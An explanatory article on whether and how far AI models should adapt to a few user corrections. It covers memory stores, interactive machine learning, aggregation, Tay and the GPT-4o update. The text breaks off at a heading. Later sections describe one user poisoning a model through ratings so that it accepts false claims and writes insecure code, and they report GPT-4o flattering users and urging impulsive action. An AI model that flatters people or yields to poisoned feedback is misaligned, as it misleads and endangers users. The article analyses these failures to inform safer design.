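# Learning from a few user corrections: whether and how far a model should change

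## What a correction is and where a model can keep it

Learning from user corrections is the part of machine learning that studies how a trained model should change when a user objects to its output. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which developers fit to examples. A correction is anything a user does to tell the system that an output was wrong or should be different. People usually correct a system because they want it to behave differently next time, but one or two corrections are weak evidence of how it should behave. The user may be mistaken or may care only about the current case, and a change that fixes one fault can worsen behaviour that was fine.

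Suppose someone uses an AI writing assistant at work. On Monday the assistant drafts an email of about 300 words, and the user types "too long". The user makes the same complaint about another email on Wednesday and a third on Friday, and cuts Friday's draft to 150 words before sending it. Earlier on Friday, the assistant also wrote a four-page report, which the user accepted without comment.

A developer could draw at least four conclusions from this week:

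- Those three drafts were too long, and nothing follows about the next one.
- Emails for this user should be shorter.
- Everything the assistant writes for this user should be shorter.
- The assistant writes at too great a length for everybody.

Each conclusion covers more future cases than the one above it. A correction's scope is the range of future cases it should apply to. The words "too long" are compatible with all four conclusions. The report that the user didn't comment on counts a little against the third, though the user may simply have been busy. The fourth needs complaints from other people to support it.

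### The forms a correction takes

How much a correction reveals depends partly on what the interface lets the user express. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, observed that learning systems normally let users only mark a prediction as wrong or supply the right one. They gave 13 students printed emails that a program had sorted into folders, with the program's reasons attached, and let them write whatever they liked on the paper. More than half of the students' 331 suggestions were about which words the program should look at. The researchers estimated that the learning methods of the time could use only about half of the suggestions.

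A thumbs-down carries the least information. It usually means that something went wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The problem could be the length, the tone or a wrong date. A label on one item is more informative because it gives the right answer for that item, for example that an email belongs in the "Personal" folder. But it doesn't give the reason, and one label is little help in deciding how to divide other emails between two folders.

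Some systems let the user change the weight of a feature, meaning any property of the input that the model uses. One of the students wanted the word "payroll" to rank above "year" among the program's reasons. This correction gives a reason, but it doesn't specify how large the change should be. It affects every email that contains either word, including emails the student never saw. The nearest equivalent in a writing assistant is a length slider, which lets the user choose how large the change is but may shorten reports as well as emails.

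Friday's edit shows an email that the user was willing to send, so it gives an acceptable length, which "too long" does not. It does not show why the user made the cut. Perhaps the two missing paragraphs repeated something the recipient already knew, and a longer email with new content would have been welcome. A free-form objection such as "too long" identifies the property at fault and the direction of the change, but not how much to change or in which cases, unless the user states them.

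Somebody then has to turn the objection into a change to the system. In *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) distinguish feedback on a few specific cases from general feedback about the subject. A radiologist gives specific feedback by annotating one X-ray and general feedback by explaining which region of an X-ray matters. Developers may have to decide which kind they have received, a task that Chen and colleagues call "rather unnatural". For example, a user who says "too long" about one draft may mean it about all of them.

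Chen and colleagues then list three things a developer can alter. The developer can change the training data, for instance by adding long drafts paired with shortened versions. Or the developer can change the loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, from L to

L′ = L + λR

where R would here measure the length of the reply and λ sets how heavily length counts. The last option is to restrict the weights themselves, so that training considers only models that write briefly. Nothing in the complaint fixes the value of λ, so even a developer who understands the user perfectly well must still choose how strongly to respond.

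### Three places to keep it

The most temporary place to keep a correction is the current conversation. A language model processes the conversation so far to produce each reply, so Monday's "too long" remains part of the input for later replies in that conversation. The model's weights don't change. The correction doesn't affect other users and ends with the conversation, and the user can undo it by asking for more detail or starting a new conversation. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes temporary chats, which come close to keeping corrections only in the conversation. They don't create or update memories, although the user can let them use existing ones. The drawback is that when the user opens a new conversation on Wednesday, the assistant writes 300 words again.

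A user-specific store keeps one person's corrections apart from the model that everyone shares. It may be a set of saved notes, a profile, or an adapter, which is a small set of trainable weights that developers attach to a language model while its original weights stay fixed. Notes and profiles add text to the model's input, while an adapter changes how the model computes its output.

ChatGPT's memory is a store of the first sort. When OpenAI launched it in April 2024, it saved notes mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember something, so three remarks of "too long" might not have been saved. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the later design, in which a background process reads across many conversations and writes a running summary. That process could turn the same three remarks into a standing preference that the user never asked ChatGPT to record.

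A preference saved as a note lasts until the user deletes it or the system revises it. Saved notes go out of date, and they can conflict with each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026) quotes OpenAI's example of a user with one note about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, so a user who wants to remove the information must delete both, and any other source that contains it. The summary that users can inspect and correct may also omit information the system still uses. A developer can detach a whole adapter at once, but removing a single correction from it is harder because the correction's effect is not stored in any one place.

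The shared model is the one set of trained weights that serves all users. A correction can change it only through further training, usually mixed with a lot of other data. OpenAI says it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, by training a candidate on examples of good responses and then on reward signals, which are scores the model is trained to raise. It then tested the candidate, tried it on a small number of users, and released it to everyone. The April 2025 update included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

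That update also shows what it takes to undo a change to the shared model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI suspected that the ratings had contributed. It first changed the standing instructions that precede every conversation, then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could not remove the effect of the ratings separately, so it also lost the update's other improvements. A change to the shared model also affects people who never complained, and it lasts until it is rolled back or a later version overrides it.

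The same complaint can end up in all three places. It begins in a conversation and may be saved to the user's memory. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use both chats and memories for training if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Where a correction is stored limits how widely it applies, but doesn't fully determine it. A memory kept for one user can't shorten anyone else's emails, but it can hold either "short emails" or "short everything". Some ChatGPT workspaces let users limit memory to a single project, which roughly confines a correction to one kind of task.

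### Interactive machine learning

Researchers studied these questions long before chatbots, under the name of interactive machine learning, in which a user gives input, sees the model change, and gives further input in response. Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000) used the phrase in the title of a report on letting users build classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Fails and Olsen brought it into the study of human-computer interaction with *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), which described a cycle of training, viewing and correcting.

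Fails and Olsen's system, Crayons, let people with no training in the field build a classifier for the pixels of an image. Knox's course slides, *Interactive Machine Learning*, reproduce the page where Fails and Olsen work through an example. The user paints a little of a hand as skin and a little of the rest as background. The first classifier assigns too much to the background, so the user paints more skin where it failed. The second finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin, so the user corrects it again. By the third round the classifier is usable. In a talk also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, Olsen said one round of labelling, training and viewing takes four to five seconds.

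Two features of Crayons made quick adaptation easier than it is for the writing assistant. Each stroke labelled many pixels at once, so a designer typically produced around 100,000 training examples, while the person with the long emails has produced three. The designer was also building a separate classifier for a particular purpose, so a bad stroke didn't affect anyone else's model. The first two classifiers in the example overgeneralised, but this did little harm because the designer could see the error on the screen and repair it within seconds.

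*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual description of interactive machine learning. In ordinary machine learning, specialists collect data, adjust the model and consult people who know the subject, and after a long cycle the model may differ drastically from its predecessor. In interactive machine learning, updates are rapid (the model changes immediately after the user's input), focused (only a particular aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). For the writing assistant, a rapid update would shorten the next email, a focused one would leave the tone alone, and an incremental one might reduce the length from 300 words to 250.

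These properties need not occur together. A remark in a conversation takes effect at once, but its effect may not be small or confined to length. OpenAI's release process for the shared model is slow and combines many adjustments in one update. Amershi and colleagues also restrict their account to people who consciously try to improve the system, so it may not cover Friday's edit if the user only wanted to get the email sent.

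### How far the model moved, and how far it should have

Adherence is how closely the change in the model matches what the user asked for. *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* (Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2019) measures it for topic models, which find themes in a collection of documents and represent each theme as a ranked list of words. When a user moves a word up or down a list, adherence is the actual change in rank divided by the change the user requested. A score of 1 means the model did exactly as asked, and a negative score means it did the opposite. If the email user wants 150 words instead of 300 and the next draft has 225, adherence is 75/150, or 0.5. But this calculation requires knowing the request, and the user had never mentioned a number before Friday.

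Instability covers changes the user didn't ask for. *Digging into user control* (2020), a study of how people react when topic models respond imperfectly to their input, uses the terms *adherence* and *instability*. If the emails shrink to 150 words and also lose their greetings, the missing greetings are instability. Shortening the reports too is instability if the user meant only emails, but adherence if they meant everything.

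Over-updating means changing the model more, or more widely, than the corrections justify. Under-updating means changing it less than they justify, so that the user must repeat them. Both are measured against the evidence, whereas adherence is measured against the user's request, so poor adherence is not always under-updating. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user added the word "injustice" to a topic about law, where it had ranked 1,035th. One system moved it to first place. Another moved it only to 631st, because the word was too rare in the news articles to rise higher. The second system adhered poorly, but it under-updated only if the user's judgement should have prevailed over the articles.

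How far a model moves depends in part on its prior strength, the number of observations for which its existing belief counts when new evidence arrives. Suppose the assistant starts from a belief that 300 words is right, with a strength of n observations, and each complaint counts as one observation in favour of 150. A weighted average gives a new target of

(300n + 3 × 150) / (n + 3)

words. With n = 3 the target falls to 225. With n = 27 it falls only to 285, and the user will probably complain again. A high prior strength is one form of damping, the general name for methods that limit how far one correction can move a model. A rule that no single complaint may shorten emails by more than 30 words would be another.

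There are three positions on what the assistant should do after that week. The first is that it should adapt at once, the second is that single corrections should stay out of the shared model, and the third is that it should adapt in weighted and limited steps. They differ on four factual questions: whether users want every correction to take effect immediately, how often users' corrections are right, what a handful of examples does to a model, and how widely one correction should apply.

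## The case for adapting after a few corrections

People who favour adapting at once argue that stronger evidence than one or two corrections will often never arrive, and that waiting for it has drawbacks too. They can hold this view while accepting that one or two corrections are weak evidence.

### Scarce personal data

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her email program to sort messages from her colleague Bob. Messages about hockey should go into the folder for the office sports pool, messages about their current project into the project folder, and the rest into a folder for Bob. Bob hasn't written to her often enough for a program to learn these rules from labelled examples. By the time he has, the hockey season may be over or the project may have changed.

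Even a billion users would not solve this problem, because nobody else's email shows where Alice wants Bob's messages to go.

Kulesza and colleagues propose getting more information from each correction instead. If Alice moves one of Bob's hockey messages into the sports folder, the program can't determine whether she moved it because of the topic or the sender. If she can specify that the word "hockey" indicates the sports folder, she removes the ambiguity, and her correction applies to every later message that contains the word. In this approach, which they call Explanatory Debugging, the program displays the reasons for its predictions and the user corrects those reasons.

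Their design principles cover explanations and corrections. Explanations should be sound (true to how the model works) and complete (leaving out nothing the model uses), without overwhelming the reader. Users should be able to make corrections directly on the explanation and reverse them. The system should show even the small changes that corrections cause, and it should "Always Honor User Feedback".

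A complicated model is hard to explain both briefly and completely. If a program weighs 10,000 words, listing only the ten most important for each prediction leaves the explanation incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues therefore chose a simple classifier for their prototype, EluciDebug, and started it with ten words. It chose a folder for each message based on how typical the message's words were of each folder and how many messages each folder held. The screen showed every word in use, with a bar for each topic. Users could add or remove words, or drag a bar to change how much a word counted.

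### The EluciDebug experiment

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people, none with more programming experience than an introductory course. Forty used the full prototype. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could only label whole messages. The task was to separate hockey newsgroup messages from baseball ones, which share words such as "player" and "team". The program began with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. After practising on messages about other subjects, participants had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as they could.

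The researchers scored each classifier by its F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of messages placed in a folder that belong there. Recall is the share of messages belonging in the folder that the classifier placed there. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 messages are about hockey, and a classifier puts 50 messages in the hockey folder, 45 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 0.45, which gives an F1 of 0.6. This is lower than the ordinary average of 0.675 because F1 penalises doing well on one measure and badly on the other.

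People who could adjust words finished with an average F1 of 0.85, against 0.77 for those who could only label. They also did less work: on average they added 34.5 words, removed 8.2, adjusted a word's importance 18.3 times and labelled 47 messages, while the other group labelled 182. Each action raised F1 by 0.34% in the first group and 0.16% in the second.

The comparison was slightly uneven because the label-only program always used ten automatically selected words, while the other group's programs ended with about 36 on average. Kulesza and colleagues had found in earlier tests that automatically selecting up to 50 words brought no improvement, so the gain probably came more from which words people chose than from how many. But a typical text classifier uses most or all of the words in its training messages, and the researchers later ran a second analysis to see what would have happened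 if theirs had too.

With all words as features, the order reversed, and the label-only group reached 0.94 while the other group reached 0.87. This analysis left out people's word adjustments and used only their labels, of which the label-only group had 182 and the other group 47. When Kulesza and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, the label-only group was never ahead.

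Rich corrections therefore work better than labelling when data is scarce, and the reverse is true when data is plentiful. Someone with more than a thousand messages and half an hour to spare can do very well by labelling, but Alice can't label 182 of Bob's messages because Bob hasn't written that many. Kulesza and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of correction where labelling is quick. They also noticed that the word controls seemed to draw people away from labelling. Three of the 40 people who had the controls labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

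The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the corrections themselves. The group with word controls also saw explanations and scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the classifier worked, against 10.4 for the others, so they may have been better at choosing which messages to label. The task also had a right answer that almost everyone agrees on. A person who says that "goalie" suggests hockey is unlikely to be wrong, but there is no such agreement about how long an email should be.

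A later system, *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020), produced a similar pattern with models whose workings users can't inspect. It builds on John McCarthy's idea of an "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it things. The method turns a remark about one feature into extra training examples. If an image classifier mistakes a skier for a skateboarder, the user can mark the skis as evidence against skateboarding. The method then finds the 50 images with the most similar regions, labels them "not skateboarding" and retrains the classifier. In tests with simulated advice on 20 image classifiers, this improved accuracy when examples were few, though the benefit may shrink as labels accumulate. In a recommender of scientific papers, advice gave no significant gain over a comparable number of extra labels, but users reported more trust and a greater sense of control.

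### When users stop giving feedback

Kulesza and colleagues base the principle of always honouring feedback on Yang and Newman's study of people living with learning thermostats, which found that users stop giving feedback to a system that appears to disregard it. They also cite research on people debugging their own spreadsheets and programs, who tend to abandon a technique if it doesn't seem useful after a few tries.

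If users generally give up when their corrections have no visible effect, a cautious system can lose the evidence it is waiting for. Suppose one user in five gives up after each correction that changes nothing. A system that waits for ten corrections from a user before it changes will receive the tenth from only about 13% of the users who made the first (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). Those users will be unusually patient or unusually annoyed, so their corrections will be a poor guide to what everyone else wanted.

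EluciDebug added each label to its training set immediately and weighted old and new labels equally. It kept the strength of word adjustments constant relative to the labels, so further labelling did not gradually dilute them. Kulesza and colleagues admit that following feedback is not always straightforward, for instance when a new correction contradicts an old one. They also accept that users can make a classifier worse, so they gave the prototype an unlimited undo button. Their case for obeying every correction depends on that button, which has no equivalent for changes to a shared model.

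The thermostat finding shows that people need to see a system respond, but not that the response must be large. EluciDebug used green and red arrows to mark every rise and fall in its confidence, including small ones, and turned a message's background grey when the message's predicted topic changed. A system that adjusted partway toward a correction and showed the change might keep its users just as well, although the EluciDebug experiment did not test this.

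### Learning from a handful of examples

Waiting for more data also seems unnecessary when people can learn from so few examples. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum described this ability mathematically in work on concept learning that began in the late 1990s. In one experiment, people had to work out which whole numbers up to 100 a computer program accepted. When they saw only that it accepted 16, their guesses varied widely. When they saw that it accepted 16, 8, 2 and 64, most concluded that it accepted powers of two.

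Tenenbaum's explanation starts from how probable the examples would be under each rule. If a rule covers k numbers and the examples are a random draw from them, the probability of any particular n examples is

(1/k)ⁿ

Only six of the 50 even numbers up to 100 are powers of two. A single example, 16, favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Four such examples favour it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, because a program that accepted all even numbers would rarely produce four powers of two in a row.

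This can't be the whole explanation, because "powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers and fits the same examples about twice as well. People hardly consider that rule because they know from experience that it is unlikely. The three complaints about long emails came on a Monday, a Wednesday and a Friday, so they perfectly fit the rule "short emails on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays". Any colleague would use the same kind of prior knowledge to dismiss that rule and try "short emails" instead.

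EluciDebug's classifier started with ten messages and had no other information about hockey. A large language model has been trained on a great deal of text about hockey, email and offices, so the argument for quick adaptation is stronger for it than for the systems of 2015. OpenAI titled its 2020 paper on GPT-3 *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that when a model gets a set of examples in its input, "it does get it".

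Other researchers think models are still well short of people at learning from a few examples. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees that models learn less from each example, but thinks the difference is one of degree and is shrinking.

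Tenenbaum's calculation also assumes that the examples are typical of the rule. Corrections often aren't, because people complain when they are irritated or have a moment to spare. Background knowledge also speeds up learning only when it fits the user. A model that has learned from its training text that most people like short emails will respond quickly and correctly to most complaints about length, but it may misinterpret a complaint from a user whose real objection was to repetition.

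### The comparison with a new employee

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made this case from his own work in his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the models' work five out of ten. He still hired people for these jobs. His editors had become very good by noticing small things about the audience and his taste, while a model stayed as good as it was on the first day.

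Patel compared teaching a language model through prompts to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student plays until she makes a mistake, and the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play a piece by the jazz saxophonist Charlie Parker without any practice. In Patel's view, no student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

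The value of a correction depends on how many times the user would otherwise have to repeat it. An employee who needs to hear "too long" once is worth more than one who needs to hear it every morning, even if both write equally well. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and he wrote in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that reaching this level might take another five to ten years.

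That later essay adds an example from a dinner conversation. A biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and it isn't worth building a training pipeline for every such small task. A new colleague can learn the difference from a few spoken corrections.

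When Patel pressed Amodei on this in the February interview, Patel rated the models at perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips but still saw no way to help them improve. Amodei replied that Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that its coding agent, Claude Code, hasn't been at the company for a year. Patel suggested that software is a special case because the code serves as a written memory. Amodei answered that a model that can read the code has picked up in minutes what a new engineer might take six months to learn. He also thought there was a good chance of solving lasting, on-the-job learning within a year or two. A reply to Patel in the newsletter Interconnects goes further, arguing that scaling up present systems will give results indistinguishable from human learning.

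The comparison supports lasting adaptation but doesn't require changing the shared model. An editor who learns Patel's taste doesn't change other editors' taste. Good employees also don't turn each remark into a permanent rule. One who is told that an email is too long might well ask whether reports should be shorter too.

### What lasts after the conversation

Language models already adapt within a conversation, as Patel acknowledges in his 2025 essay. When he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph and shows it the result, it can make good suggestions for the next one. His complaint is that this understanding "is lost by the end of the session". The two sides agree that models respond to corrections, but disagree about how much of the response lasts and in what form.

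Some of what a model learns in a conversation is now kept afterwards, so *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* goes too far in claiming that all of it vanishes. *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, by Hornstein, reports that Claude Code has an "auto memory" that takes notes on users' preferences and feedback, much as ChatGPT's memory does. By September 2026 Patel's own team was using an assistant that suggests edits from a file of his preferences, according to a sponsor's message that accompanied Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

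Notes can leave out the reason for a correction. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes reverse an improvement they had worked out together because the summary of their session didn't include the reason for it. Notes can also have too much influence. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a test with an irrelevant note about apples, which Claude ignored but another model, Kimi K2.5, always brought up. The same paper predicts that saved notes and longer inputs will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

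In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel objects that some things won't fit into notes. He returns to the saxophone example, this time with the students writing notes for each other, and concludes that at some point the experience has to go into the brain. Companies are already trying to do this for models. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* presents the start-up Engram, which trains a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows the company as well as someone who has worked there for several years.

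How much a model gains by learning from a correction, rather than just storing it in a note, depends on the correction. "Keep my emails under 150 words" fits in a note, and a model that reads the note before writing has little more to learn about how long that user's emails should be. But Patel's editors know which moments of a three-hour interview will hold an audience, and he doubts that anyone could write that knowledge down.

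## The case for keeping single corrections out of a shared model

Patel's editors can learn his taste without changing how anyone else's editors work. People who want to keep single corrections out of a shared model want AI systems to work the same way. When a user types "too long", the system would shorten that user's emails at once, through the conversation or a user-specific store, and log the complaint. Developers would change the shared model only after collecting many corrections, discarding the unreliable ones and testing a new version.

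A mistaken lesson affects more people when it is stored in a shared model. Suppose a user objects to repetition in an email, but the system concludes that the user wants short emails. If it saves that conclusion as a note, only that user gets emails that are too brief, and they can delete the note. The same mistake in the shared weights would shorten everyone's emails, and most people would have no idea why. Even if only one correction in twenty were wrong, a model that learned from 1,000 corrections a day would pick up 50 wrong lessons a day.

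Some users also give false corrections on purpose. If they can alter only their own personal store, they cannot make anyone else's assistant worse, so they have little to gain.

A developer who retrains the shared model also has to test it again, because training on complaints about emails may change how the model writes reports or answers medical questions. The tests take about as much work after one correction as after ten thousand, so it makes sense to collect corrections into batches. Changes can also interact, so testing each one alone is not enough. Ten optional changes allow 1,024 combinations, and developers need to test the one they intend to release.

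The last reason is privacy, since a correction often contains the detail that made it necessary, as in "no, the clinic moved my operation to the 14th". A user-specific store returns that detail only to the person who supplied it, while a shared model trained on it might repeat it to a stranger. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google asks people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see or Google to use to improve its services. The detail is also harder to remove from a trained model. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training but doesn't change models that Anthropic has already trained.

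### From a complaint to a release

The process starts with a log of user complaints. A complaint means little without the draft it refers to, so a useful record also includes the request, the draft, the model version and what the user did next.

Developers then filter the log. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes a method in which a language model splits each message into parts and compares each part with the original task. A part can support a lasting change to the model's default behaviour, a change that applies only under certain conditions, or no change. If a user writes "too long, and now put it into French", the remark about length may be a correction, but the translation is a new request, so it would be a mistake to train the model to write in French by default.

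Filtering is difficult partly because users may be polite even when the model has failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models each night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. The tasks were online shopping and customer service with simulated users, and the 127 runs lasted from two weeks to a year. One judge, a separate model that used the users' reactions to assess each attempt, counted polite remarks from users who were giving up as signs of success. Three of the five models trained with this judge collapsed after the first night's training.

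Another judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models that used it performed nearly as well as models whose judge knew the true outcomes. Their performance then declined because they had too few lessons, though the lessons were still accurate. In the customer-service tasks, customers couldn't see whether the assistant had done what they asked, and 80% of the accepted lessons came from failures for which a customer had thanked it. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, models finished worse when more of their lessons came from failures. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation.

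The models in these experiments were far smaller than commercial ones, but the problem of polite users isn't limited to small models. Each model also stored what it learned in its own adapter. Storing updates separately for each user therefore confines a bad update to one person's assistant, but that assistant can still get much worse.

After filtering, developers aggregate, which means combining corrections from many people. Suppose the best length for a certain kind of email is t words. User i asks for

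cᵢ = t + b + eᵢ

words, where b is an error that all the users share and eᵢ is that user's own error. If the individual errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the average request of n users differs from t + b by an amount whose standard deviation is

σ / √n

If σ is 100 words, the individual error left in the average is about 58 words for three users and one word for 10,000. Averaging over many users removes almost all of this error but none of the shared bias b. If people complain about long emails more readily than about short ones, averaging a million complaints will still give a length that is too short.

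Developers then train a candidate model and test it. OpenAI describes automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, and sessions in which experienced staff use the candidate and judge how it behaves. Developers then run A/B tests, in which they give the new model to a small number of users and compare their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for the feature in its Copilot coding assistant that suggests a programmer's next edit. After the automated tests, its engineers try each candidate in their own work, and they test only the most promising ones on a small percentage of real requests.

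The developer releases the candidate if it passes and keeps the previous version so that it can roll back the change.

### What the companies do with corrections

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may train future models on consumers' conversations under certain conditions. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among other services that collect conversations, and explains how users can opt out.

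OpenAI's setting for training on personal chats is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, users of the Free, Plus and Pro plans can turn it off and keep their chat history, and the memory controls are separate. While the training setting is on, OpenAI may also train on saved memories. OpenAI doesn't train on business accounts by default, so if the person with the long emails uses one at work, the three complaints may shape that person's later drafts but will not contribute to the shared model unless the employer opts in. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data.

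According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company uses chats from Claude's consumer plans for training if the user allows it or joins a programme such as its trusted testers, and it may also use conversations that its safety systems flag.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves individual topics while the user chats. By default, it doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health or religion, and it never saves government ID numbers. The user can edit a topic, and the change applies to every conversation from then on. This is close to what defenders of the separate store want, because the user can make a correction that takes effect immediately, and later reverse it, without changing the shared weights. Claude may still apply a saved topic in the wrong cases.

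When a person's Keep Activity setting is on, Google can use their activity to train its models. Human reviewers read some of the chats, assess whether replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. The reviewers do some of the filtering, so the model learns from their judgement as well as the user's. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years.

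Rating a reply can share more than the user expects. If someone who has opted out of training gives ChatGPT a thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. After a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after removing the link to the user's ID. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of that person's chats. Because a single click can add a lot of private text to the log, it is more important that the company filters the log before training.

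### Tay

People often cite Tay as a chatbot that users taught to be offensive. Microsoft built in filters, ran user studies and stress-tested Tay before launching it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and expected it to improve by talking to more people. Within a day Tay was posting abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked.

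Much of the abuse may have involved no learning. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, many of the offensive tweets came from a "repeat after me" function, which let users dictate what Tay posted. A program can repeat a sentence without any change to its weights. Some offensive replies did not involve the function, and it is unclear whether Microsoft built the function in or Tay acquired it. In its account, Microsoft doesn't identify the vulnerability or state that the attack changed Tay's weights.

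Tay is weak evidence that hostile users can retrain a shared model. It is better evidence of the limits of testing, because Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users and still had not prepared it for a crowd working together to make it misbehave.

### False feedback from one user

Clearer evidence comes from *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a company that trains its model on the kind of user ratings commercial chatbots collect. One hostile user could only write prompts and rate the replies, but a few hundred of that user's ratings, mixed with ordinary feedback, changed how the model answered everyone. In separate experiments, the model became more likely to accept claims about an invented animal, accept false financial news, and write insecure code.

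Adding honest feedback helped less than one might expect, because the effect of the hostile ratings depended mainly on their number rather than their share of the total. It remained strong even when honest ratings outnumbered them a hundred to one. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile ratings all push the model in one direction, while most honest ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. For example, ratings of recipes can't correct an error about share prices. The averaging formula doesn't apply here because one person's deliberate errors are neither independent nor zero on average.

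The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would probably have missed the problem.

The experiment used two small open-weight models, and commercial companies may have defences that outsiders can't examine. The strongest results on false facts came from multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked open questions about invented facts or false news, the model mostly went back to what it had learned before. Even when half of the 10,000 ratings were hostile, it gave the false information in only 16% of its answers. The effect on code was stronger, and the flaw appeared in 60% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suspect it is easier to make a model favour something it already does occasionally than to teach it something that contradicts its knowledge.

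A company could reduce the risk by limiting how much one account contributes to training. That would hinder a lone user, but a coordinated group like the one Microsoft described could spread its ratings over many accounts. Developers would also need to test the model on the subjects where a new batch of feedback had changed it most.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update even though the update had gone through most of the recommended procedure. OpenAI began the release on 24 April, completed it the next day, and knew by Sunday the 27th that something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

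The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought the ratings had probably added to the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

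An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose training gives each reply a total score of

(1 − w)P + wU

where P is the main signal, U is the signal from users' ratings and w is the weight of the ratings. A frank reply scores 0.8 on P and 0.5 on U, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3w. Flattery wins once w exceeds one third.

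More ratings would not have helped, because they would only have measured the flattering reply's 0.9 more precisely. Users share a liking for agreement, and this shared error is the b in the earlier formula.

The same preference may also have affected OpenAI's A/B tests, which rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests looked good too, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

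OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, concedes that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let individual users adjust ChatGPT's behaviour, which would move some preferences out of the shared model. In its fuller account, OpenAI concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch, and promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

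The failure weakens any claim that aggregation and testing are enough. It doesn't strengthen the case for learning from each rating as it arrives, because a model trained that way would have learned the same tendency to agree with users. The shift would probably have been gradual, which would have made it harder to notice the change and to decide which version to restore. OpenAI lacked a test that didn't depend on what users liked in the moment and that could block the release.

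User-specific stores don't remove this problem. OpenAI saw cases where a user's saved memory made flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

### Retraining every few hours

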